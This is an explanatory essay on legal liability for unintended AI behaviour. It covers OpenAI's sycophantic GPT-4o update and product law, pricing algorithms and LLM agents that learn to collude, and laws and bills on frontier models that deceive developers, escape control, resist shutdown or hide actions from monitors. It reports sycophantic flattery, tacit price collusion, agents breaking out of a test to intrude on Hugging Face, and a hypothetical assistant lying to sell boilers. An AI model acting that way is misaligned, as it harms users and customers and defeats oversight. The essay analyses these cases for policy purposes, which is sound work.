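OpenAI has given the clearest public account of how a chatbot acquires a trait that its maker did not want. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

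OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, or training on rewards. Several reward signals score each reply on qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and OpenAI decides how much weight to give each signal. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

An example with invented numbers shows what such a change can do. A user describes a reckless business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9.

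| Weight on main signal / thumbs | Frank reply | Flattering reply | Reply that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.63 | Frank |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 | Flattering |

In both rows, the developer has asked only for a little more of what users like, and nobody has asked for flattery. OpenAI's own explanation was more complicated. In what it called an early assessment, it thought that several changes, including ones to memory and to how current the model's information was, had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

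OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published guidelines discouraged it, but no test in the release process measured it.

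The company therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few people's unease. It released the update, and later said this was "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April its staff could see the problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that desirable qualities can have "unintended side effects", and that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

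So sycophancy was unintended but hardly unforeseen. Adam Raine died before this update came out, so it cannot have contributed to his death. The update still matters to his parents' case because OpenAI has admitted that, as late as April 2025, it was releasing models without checking for a trait the parents say harmed their son.

### What would the safer design have been?

Suppose a man told ChatGPT that weekend that he had stopped taking his psychiatric medicine. ChatGPT warmly praised him for stopping, and he ended up badly hurt. To win under the risk-utility test, he would have to show what OpenAI should have supplied instead.

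The obvious candidate is the previous version of GPT-4o. It worked, and OpenAI restored it in about a day, so it was clearly practical. Courts differ on whether a jury would hear that the update was withdrawn. Federal judges generally exclude evidence of later repairs as proof of a defect, so that companies are not afraid to make them, but California's courts have allowed it in strict liability cases since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The comparison also works only for people hurt by the update, and the Raines and many other claimants are suing over earlier versions.

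His lawyers could instead propose the same update with less weight on the thumbs-up signal. This addresses the cause more directly, but it's harder to prove. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, so an expert would have to retrain the model, or at least compare intermediate versions, to show that reducing this weight alone would have been enough. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and may still have those versions, which a court could order it to hand over.

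The third possibility, a sycophancy test before release, is the easiest to describe but fits product law worst, because a test is not part of a design. The model would have behaved the same way whether or not anyone had measured it. The missing test works better as evidence of negligence than as a design defect. The man would have to show that a reasonable company would have run the test and that the result would have stopped the release. OpenAI has since added such tests and promised to block releases over behaviour of this kind, which helps his case. It also helps him that a set of test conversations would cost little compared with the likely harm. Even if only one user in ten million were seriously harmed, 500 million users would mean 50 injuries.

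### A defect that nobody can point to

A defect is harder to identify in a language model than in a car, where a lawyer can show the jury a faulty fuel tank. A model contains billions of numbers, no single one of which is faulty, and even the developer usually can't say which of them produced a particular reply. The company will argue that if the claimant can't name the defect, there is no alternative design to compare with the model's, and the jury is being asked to infer a defect from the fact that someone was harmed.

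Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, try to answer this kind of argument on its own terms. They study the false legal citations that chatbots invent, using a model reduced to a single attention head, the component that sets how much each earlier word affects the next one. In their worked example, the model produces six correct pieces of legal reasoning and then, at a point they can calculate, switches to a fabricated case. They conclude that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk. The conclusion is reasonable, but the calculation supports it only weakly, because they assigned the numbers for each type of content themselves and a commercial model has many layers of such heads. Lawyers had already been filing invented cases for years, which is better evidence of foreseeability than the calculation.

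A claimant probably doesn't need to examine a model's internal workings. Courts have long judged drugs by their effects on patients, often before anyone understood the mechanism. A claimant can similarly show that a trait appears in one version of a model and disappears in another by giving both versions the same conversations and counting how often the trait occurs.

Many claimants blame the decision to release the model. Tech Justice Law Project filed *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) for Jacob Irwin, who spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities. It alleges that OpenAI cut short its safety testing and that his illness "was not a glitch or an unforeseen edge case". This argument is good in negligence but weaker in strict liability, where it doesn't matter how hastily the company launched the product. That may be why *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), another of the group's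 complaints, pleads defective design in both negligence and strict liability.

Strict liability works better when the alleged defect is a missing safeguard. An age check, or a filter that interrupts conversations about suicide, is a separate part that engineers can describe, price and add without knowing why the model behaves as it does. The court in *Garcia* accepted allegations of this kind. A company can still dispute whether the safeguard would have been an improvement. A copyright filter can compare a reply with a known text, but a self-harm filter has no such text to check against. It will also interrupt novelists and nurses who raise the subject for their work, and may cut off a desperate person at the worst moment. The risk-utility test suits this dispute because it requires the jury to weigh these harms against the lives a filter might save.

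*Garcia*'s distinction between design and expression is hard to apply to sycophancy, however. An age check is clearly design, and a sentence about suicide is arguably expression. Sycophancy is a tendency that training put into the model, but users encounter it only in the model's words. If judges call it expression, product law will cover the filters around a model but not the model's own behaviour. It should arguably count as design, because OpenAI chose the reward signals and they convey no message.

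The objection still mostly holds when the claim concerns a single strange reply that nobody can reproduce. The claimant could not show that another version of the model would have avoided the reply, and no engineer would have known to build a filter for it. Under the *Restatement* he would probably lose. In California he might not, because the company has to justify the design once he has proved that it caused his injury. He would still have to show that the reply resulted from the design.

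### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle part of this by passing the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products nationwide. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* quotes a definition that includes systems pursuing "machine-defined objectives", so a company could not avoid the Act by showing that no human had set the goal.

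According to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable care in design, gave inadequate warnings, broke an express warranty or, under strict liability, sold a product that was "defective and unreasonably dangerous". A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* adds that individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue in federal court within four years. They could sue even over harm that happened before the Act passed, which may be unfair to companies that could not have planned for it.

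The bill would settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, but claimants would still have to show what was wrong with the design. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still with the Senate Judiciary Committee, with no action since its introduction. If Congress does not pass it before the present session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

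## Pricing algorithms that learn to collude: a ban defined by a test

Claimants in the chatbot cases struggle to say exactly what is wrong with the design. Pricing software can also cause harm that nobody intended, but that harm is easier to define because economists can compare what customers pay with what they would pay under competition. The law may still not forbid such pricing, because competition law mainly prohibits agreements between competitors, and programs can learn to keep prices high without one. Joseph Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019) proposes banning such programs based on how they set prices, whatever their owners intended.

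### The agreement requirement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts read this as requiring an agreement, and in practice they look for evidence that the competitors communicated. The economist Harrington defines collusion as a scheme of rewards and punishments in which each firm keeps its price high while the others do and cuts it if one of them undercuts. Collusion in this sense is legal if two managers arrive at it just by watching each other's prices, but it is a crime if they talk and agree to it.

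Judges tolerate this gap because they don't know how to close it. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, wrote in 1988 that such pricing is undesirable, but that a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to react. Courts also cannot see a manager's strategy. If two petrol stations raise their prices on the same morning, they may be colluding, or they may both be paying more for fuel.

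Suppose two booksellers each buy a program that experiments with prices and keeps whatever earns the most. Neither manager knows about the other's program or can predict what their own will do. Harrington argues that if prices settle at a high level, there is no agreement, because the managers had no shared understanding and a court is unlikely to find one between two programs. The US Department of Justice said much the same in 2017 about firms that independently adopt the same pricing program. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) describes a similar gap in Article 101 of the EU's treaty.

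### Programs that punished undercutting

When Harrington wrote, the evidence that programs could learn to collude came from very simple simulations. The best-known experiment, reported soon afterwards in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action will earn in each situation. Two programs sold competing products in a simulated market. Each could choose among 15 prices and stored only the prices from the previous period. They began by choosing at random and gradually experimented less. Nobody told them to collude, and they could not communicate.

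In 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, the programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. On a scale from 0% for competitive profits to 100% for a monopolist's, their profits averaged between 70% and 90%. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its own, and both usually returned to the old level within five to seven periods. The retaliation made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, or made them value only immediate profit, most of the extra profit disappeared. This is good evidence that the threat of retaliation kept prices high. Profits fell to 64% on the same scale with three sellers and 56% with four.

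It is less clear that this happens in real markets. At typical settings, the programs took about 850,000 periods to stabilise. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing. According to Hartline, Long and Zhang's *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), den Boer and colleagues examined the same Q-learning method in detail and did not think the simulations showed that it systematically learns to collude. Other methods often produce competitive prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues paired seven standard learning programs with one another and with copies of themselves, and 25 of the 28 pairings ended near the competitive price. They left out Q-learning, and their sellers offered identical goods, so the cheaper seller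 took every customer.

The main evidence from a real market is Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations. According to Hartline and colleagues, prices rose substantially where two rival stations had both switched to pricing by algorithm. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that margins rose only when all local competitors had adopted it. If the software had just been better at finding profitable prices, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. The pattern therefore suggests weaker competition, although it does not show how the programs caused it.

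### Language models as sellers

Language models remove the long training period, because a shop can just ask one to set its prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in a market much like Calvano's. They tested two sets of instructions, each in 21 runs of 300 periods. In every period an agent saw up to 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written earlier. Both sets of instructions asked for the highest long-run profit and did not mention collusion. One repeated that the agent should protect profits, while the other added that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more.

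Prices rose above the competitive level under both, and the first produced profits close to a monopolist's. The agents' notes sometimes warned against price wars. To test whether these warnings affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. That agent's price then rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

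The researchers also asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and it answered that it would not. Two honest merchants could therefore get that assurance from the model and still end up overcharging their customers. Fish and colleagues quote a warning that Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, gave companies in 2026: "'The model did it' is not compliance." But Glad was talking about what makes a compliance programme serious, and the Sherman Act still requires an agreement.

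Keppo and colleagues found that this kind of collusion is fragile. They used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and varied the sellers.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two models, one with less market data | 7% |
| One patient model and one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
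| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Real sellers differ in most of these ways, so experiments with pairs of identical sellers probably overstate the danger. But a few companies supply most of the leading language models, so many small shops may end up with similar agents.

How a seller sets up the model also affects whether prices stay high. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, agents that chose a single price each period, based on the full history of their rival's prices, kept prices high. Agents that received only a summary of past results, and revised their pricing plan every 25 periods, moved towards competitive prices. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) similarly finds that collusion depends strongly on what information a program bases its price on. A regulator would therefore have to examine the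 whole system as the seller runs it, including the instructions and data it receives.

### Harrington's ban

Harrington argues that a court can examine a pricing program's strategy in a way that it cannot examine a manager's thoughts, because the program's strategy is "in principle, observable". He would therefore make it unlawful to use a pricing program with certain properties that support prices above the competitive level, without requiring proof of an agreement. The ban would be *per se*, meaning that the authorities would not have to prove that the program had harmed the market. They could show that a program had a forbidden property by reading its code, or by feeding it data and observing the prices it chose. Harrington expects code to reveal little about programs built on neural networks, so most cases would depend on testing the program with data.

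He does not claim to know yet which properties belong on the list, and he sets out a research programme for finding them:

1. Run many learning programs in simulated markets, and record which markets end with competitive prices and which with high ones.
2. Look for properties that the programs have in the high-price markets but not in the competitive ones.
3. Run the simulations again with those properties forbidden, and check that high prices become rarer and that competitive prices are not distorted.

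A company could build the same test into its software and run it regularly to find out whether it was breaking the law. It would have a reason to do so, since ignorance would be no defence. Harrington would base the ban on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not mention agreements. He thinks the Commission could treat a program that rewards and punishes rivals as such a method. A court would not have to find a meeting of minds, but it would have to accept a broad reading of the section.

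### What a test would look for

Suppose two shops sell the same headphones, which cost them $10 a pair, and each can charge $13 or $15. These invented figures show one shop's daily sales and profit.

| | Rival charges $13 | Rival charges $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges $13 | 50 sales, $150 | 90 sales, $270 |
| Shop charges $15 | 8 sales, $40 | 45 sales, $225 |

The shop earns more that day by charging $13, whatever the rival does. Competition should therefore bring both shops to $13, with a profit of $150 each. They would each earn $225 if both charged $15, but then either could make $270 by undercutting the other.

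A program can remove the temptation to undercut by retaliating for one day. A shop that undercuts earns $270 on the first day and $150 on the second, a total of $420, but it would have earned $450 over the two days by keeping its price at $15. Two such programs can keep the price at $15 indefinitely, and after a while there may be no price cuts for an investigator to notice.

Harrington's tester gives the program each possible history, keeps costs and demand the same, and records the price the program chooses next. The tester therefore does not have to wait for a particular history to occur in the market.

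| Yesterday's prices (own, rival's) | Competitive program | Retaliating program | Price-matching program |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15, $15 | $13 | $15 | $15 |
| $15, $13 | $13 | $13 | $13 |
| $13, $15 | $13 | $13 | $15 |
| $13, $13 | $13 | $15 | $13 |

The retaliating program charges $15 until either shop undercuts that price. It then drops to $13 for a day before going back to $15. The tester has kept cost and demand constant, so neither can explain these price changes.

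In a market as simple as this one, Harrington would ban any program that ties its price to a rival's past prices. He does not recommend that rule for real markets, where a rival's price can help a shop estimate demand. The price-matching program shows how hard it is to decide which programs to ban. Shoppers usually welcome a shop that matches its competitor's price, but two price-matching programs that both start at $15 will keep charging $15.

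### Auditing the sales data instead

Hartline, Long and Zhang would examine the data a pricing program records while in use, rather than the program itself. Their audit measures calibrated regret, which is roughly how much more a seller could have earned by consistently replacing one of its prices with another, given what its rivals and customers were doing at the time. If a headphone shop and its rival both charge $15, and the shop earns $225 a day when it could have earned $270, its regret is $45 a day. If both charge $13, the shop has no regret, because charging $15 would have reduced its earnings to $40.

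The calculation leaves out what the rival might do later. A shop that stays at $15 because it fears retaliation therefore fails the audit, even though its caution makes good business sense. The auditor does not need evidence of intent or communication. A seller can also pass the audit regardless of what its rivals do, which makes the rule fairer than one that depends on the combined behaviour of several companies.

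To calculate regret, the auditor has to know how many headphones the shop would have sold at $13. The original audit solved this by requiring every program to try every price occasionally. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) dropped that requirement, since an honest seller may have reasons to avoid some prices. For prices the seller has not tried, the auditor now assumes the highest regret that the data allow.

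Hartline and colleagues also found a way to cheat the test. If the shop persuades the auditor that a pair of headphones costs it $12 rather than $10, charging $15 appears to earn $135 a day and undercutting only $90, so the regret disappears. They would let the regulator investigate which costs are reasonable for the industry. An invoice would establish the cost of headphones, but the cost of one more airline passenger is much easier to dispute.

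### False alarms, daily retraining and parallel prices

Any such test will sometimes condemn a competitive program. Harrington would judge a proposed list of forbidden properties by its likelihood ratio, the chance that it catches a collusive program divided by the chance that it catches a competitive one. A test that catches 80% of collusive programs and wrongly flags 4% of competitive ones would have a high ratio, 20. But if only 100 of 10,000 programs are collusive, it would flag 80 of those and 396 competitive ones.

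Harrington hopes for much better accuracy, because the features that make pricing software useful seem different from those that sustain collusion. A program can estimate demand, react quickly to the market and tailor prices to customers without influencing its rivals' future prices. He calls this a first impression that needs research. If the two sets of features prove hard to separate, he would accept a rule that weighs a program's benefits against its tendency to collude. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) suggests using statistical tests more gently, as a safe harbour for programs that pass.

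Retraining also complicates testing, because a program that learns every day may have changed by the time a regulator tests it, and the version that overcharged customers last year may no longer exist. Harrington replies that a program can adjust its prices constantly while its response to undercutting stays much the same. Hartline, Long and Zhang are more sceptical of testing with artificial inputs, because no tester can try more than a fraction of the possible market conditions, and a dishonest company could design its software to behave well under test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. Their audit covers whatever version was running at the time, so it still works if the program has since been retrained, but it finds collusion only after customers have paid.

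The objection about harmless parallel pricing, which has troubled judges for decades, has a better answer. Hotels in a business district all charge more during the week because demand is higher. Each would pass the audit, since raising the price is the profitable response to weekday demand even if the others do not retaliate. The same applies to petrol stations when the price of crude oil rises.

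A more serious difficulty is that prices can stay high without retaliation. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that near-monopoly prices can persist when one seller uses a standard learning program and another sets its prices to exploit that program. A test for retaliation would not detect this. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) argues that this isn't collusion, because one of the two sellers is behaving competitively. That may be the right use of the word, but customers are overcharged either way. According to *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026), sellers can also coordinate in ways that neither a check of price levels nor a regret audit detects.

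### California's AB 325 and New York's rent law

Legislators have so far focused on software that several competitors share. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that the software let landlords share confidential information and align their rents. Competitors who use shared software have at least chosen to join a common system.

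California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers every industry. It applies to a "common pricing algorithm", defined as a method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence prices (quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke, *Algorithmic Accountability*). The data can be public (Alston & Bird, 2025), so a language model that two shops both use to track each other's prices might meet the definition.

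They would still not break the law merely by using it. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) quotes the operative section, which forbids using or distributing such an algorithm only "as part of a contract, combination in the form of a trust, or conspiracy". The Act also forbids coercing someone to adopt a price that the algorithm recommends, but nobody coerces anyone when two programs learn separately. Legislators dropped an early draft's ban on algorithms that use competitors' non-public data. The Act does not cover a seller that develops its own pricing program, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*.

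AB 325 makes it easier to start a case, because a complaint no longer has to include facts suggesting that the companies did not act independently. This may help customers get far enough for a court to order a company to hand over its records. But they must still prove an agreement at trial, and records showing that the program learned to charge high prices by itself would help the company.

*AB 325 and SB 763* (Adams James, Ohana and Smith) contrasts California's general rule with New York's A1417B, which deals only with housing. The New York law targets software that collects information from several landlords and recommends rents, and it covers landlords who knowingly or recklessly follow those recommendations. A tenant can rely on the landlords' use of a shared service instead of proving that they met and agreed. That brings the law closer to a ban on behaviour than California's is. But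 it does not apply if two landlords run separate programs that learn from public listings to keep rents high, because the landlords share no service.

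## Laws and bills that name the behaviour

Harrington's proposed ban describes what a pricing program does, regardless of what its owner wanted. Since 2025 legislators have tried to describe the behaviour of the most capable AI models in much the same way. Their laws and bills mention models that escape control, deceive their developers or resist shutdown. Most of these laws and bills only require the company to report such behaviour, and few forbid it.

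### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Their developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident". Four kinds of event count, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and death or injury results
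- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model uses deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The fourth kind does not require a victim, and it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Developers often build such tests, and the state would learn little from a report of every deception they elicit.

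The Act does not make the behaviour itself an offence, but a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report it. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, so a company that promised to withdraw a deceptive model would be liable if it broke the promise. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this approach as favouring transparency and disclosure over control or restrictions on capability.

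An analysis for the California Legislature records that legislators narrowed the Act as it went through, limiting some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. The risk must be "foreseeable and material" and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a model that helps make a weapon, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a model caused a billion-dollar disaster of a kind nobody could have foreseen, and no one was hurt, its developer could argue that it had nothing to report, even though the law is meant to give warning of surprises.

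New York's legislature first passed a wider definition of a safety incident, which could include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the event suggested critical harm, according to Mondaq's summary, *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the Act closer to California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the Act now uses California's term, "critical safety incident". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the changes kept the 72-hour reporting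 deadline but lowered the fines. The maximum for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

Illinois followed in 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Daily Herald describes it as modelled on the other two laws, and it repeats California's four categories almost word for word.

### The federal bills

Congress had passed none of the federal bills by early December 2026, so they face the same January deadline as the AI LEAD Act. The oldest is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill's latest action as its referral to a committee on the day it was introduced.

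Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" covers a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, deviates from rules, changes safety constraints without authorisation, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues unintended goals, subverts oversight or shutdown, or "otherwise" behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity. This is the fullest description of unintended behaviour in any of the texts, but there is no legal consequence when a model behaves in one of these ways. The definition only determines what the Department of Energy tests for. A developer that releases a model without joining the testing programme faces a fine of at least $1 million a day, but a developer whose model does badly in the tests may still release it.

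Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists it as being with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) reports that Moran sees it as an early-warning mechanism. Developers would have to report that a model had tried to evade oversight, deceive its operators or obtain unauthorised access, even if the attempt did no harm. They would also have to report some near misses, in which only luck prevented a serious danger.

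Moran's exception for evaluations is narrower than California's. It applies only if the evaluation alone drew out the behaviour, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate that the model would do something similar in production. The bill also bars anyone from using the report against the company in court, although a claimant may rely on facts found independently.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) was introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Its sponsors are Moran and Representative Ted Lieu, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill covers conduct "unintended by a developer or operator" that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. It also covers a model that interferes with a lawful order to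 shut it down, hides an ability or action from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, even if no harm results. In any of these cases, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to restrict the model or shut it down.

All four kinds count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) as something done in a controlled environment, but it does not define "other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face. A company in the same position could therefore argue that the bill did not apply to it, an outcome the bill's sponsors almost certainly did not want.

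Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on the same day. It starts from California's four categories but drops the requirement of death or injury, so "loss of control" alone must be reported. The Act doesn't define that phrase, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, interprets it as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. According to the commentary, a separate power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, including one used only inside the company, but only if there is an imminent catastrophic risk. Wilfully disobeying such an order would be a crime. The Act would displace the reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois.

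### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta refused. Signatories must assess the risk of loss of control, which the code describes as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

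These developers must report an incident only if it is serious. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. If a model copies its own weights to an outside computer, the five-day deadline applies. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the underlying duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

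The code also comes close to a prohibition. A company that signs it promises not to go ahead with a model unless the company has judged the risks acceptable. But the company also writes the criteria for acceptable risk, so it decides how strict the promise is.

| Law or bill | Behaviour | Must harm follow? | What the company must know | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Loss of control | Death or injury | It has discovered the incident | Report in 15 days |
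| SB 53 | Deceiving the developer | No, but catastrophic risk must rise | It has discovered the incident | Report in 15 days |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | Report in 72 hours |
| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Seven kinds of loss of control; scheming | No | Nothing | Federal testing |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Evasion, deception, unauthorised access | No | Knowledge or reasonable belief | Report in 7 days; fine of up to $2 million a day for failing to |
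| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Unintended conduct | Ten deaths or $100 million | Awareness, for the report only | Report in 15 days; possible shutdown order; up to $20 million a day for defying it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Resisting shutdown, hiding, unintended goals | No | Awareness, for the report only | The same |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Loss of control, undefined | No | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | Report in 72 hours; up to $1 million a day for failing to |
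| EU code | Serious incident | Generally serious harm | Awareness of the model's involvement | Report in 2–15 days |

In nearly every row, the company's duty begins with something it has learned. A developer that hasn't noticed an incident has nothing to report.

### If a human had done it

A legislature that wants to go further can borrow the rules that already apply to people. Under a human-conduct test, a court asks whether what the AI did would have been wrong if a human had done it. SB 53 makes limited use of this test in its list of catastrophic risks, which includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.

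Illinois SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, introduced in February 2026, applies the test to chatbots and children. It defines a child safety risk as a foreseeable risk that a chatbot will behave towards a minor in a way that, in a human, "would be deemed to intentionally or recklessly" cause injury or severe emotional distress.

Suppose a 14-year-old girl tells a chatbot that she has fainted twice while dieting, and it praises her discipline and encourages her to eat less. A court would ask whether an adult who had read the same messages and sent the same replies would have been reckless. The adult probably would have been, since the girl had mentioned the fainting. As in Gervais and Nay's approach to intent, nobody has to decide whether the chatbot has a mind.

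If the girl were injured, a large chatbot provider would have 15 days to report it and could be fined up to $50,000 for breaking the Act. The bill also forbade a large developer to use or deploy a frontier model if that would pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", a term that includes California's list of human crimes. This is one of the few real prohibitions in the American texts, and it applies to the company's decision rather than to the model's conduct. The bill did not directly forbid the chatbot's replies. It went to a Senate committee on 18 February, according to its official page, *SB3261* (2026), and had not passed either chamber by mid-May, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026). The state enacted the milder SB 315.

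A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, would have imposed strict liability using the same test. The developer of an advanced model would have had to pay for an injury to someone who was not using the model, if the same conduct by a human would have been negligent, an intentional civil wrong or a crime. The rule was meant for cases in which the user neither intended the injury nor had reason to foresee it. The bill did not pass that year. After the Hugging Face break-in, prosecutors lacked a rule for attributing an agent's apparent intention to a company. The bill would have supplied one, but only for compensation, not punishment.

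The test is harder to apply when the crime depends on what the imagined human knew. Suppose an agent that manages a hospital's supplies cancels an oxygen order to meet a savings target, and a patient dies. A clerk who did that by mistake might be negligent, while one who did the same thing knowing the ward was running out might be guilty of a serious crime. A court could examine the information the agent had and any reasoning it recorded, but it would have to assume that the agent understood that information as a clerk would.

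The test also reproduces the gaps in human law, so two pricing programs that learned to keep prices high without an agreement would pass.

### Forbidding an effect

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. The wording echoes EU competition law, which bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, would have banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques "in order to" distort someone's behaviour harmfully, so a company could have answered that it had no such purpose.

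The first ban in Article 5 applies only if four conditions are met. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

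Suppose a shopping assistant is trained to increase boiler sales. It learns that customers buy more when told their old boiler may poison them, and a pensioner spends most of his savings on a new one he did not need. Nobody at the company wrote the lie or knew of it. Under the 2021 draft, the company would have had a good defence. Under the final text, it doesn't matter much that the company had no such purpose, because the assistant deceived him and caused a harmful purchase. The company could be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

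The company could argue over the word "purposefully", at least if the assistant had used emotional pressure instead of a lie. In its February 2025 guidelines, which do not bind courts, the Commission says that a system can pick up manipulative techniques in training and use them without its provider intending it. Article 5 also bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. This ban applies to the same "objective, or the effect" but does not contain the word "purposefully", so it may suit the pensioner's case better.

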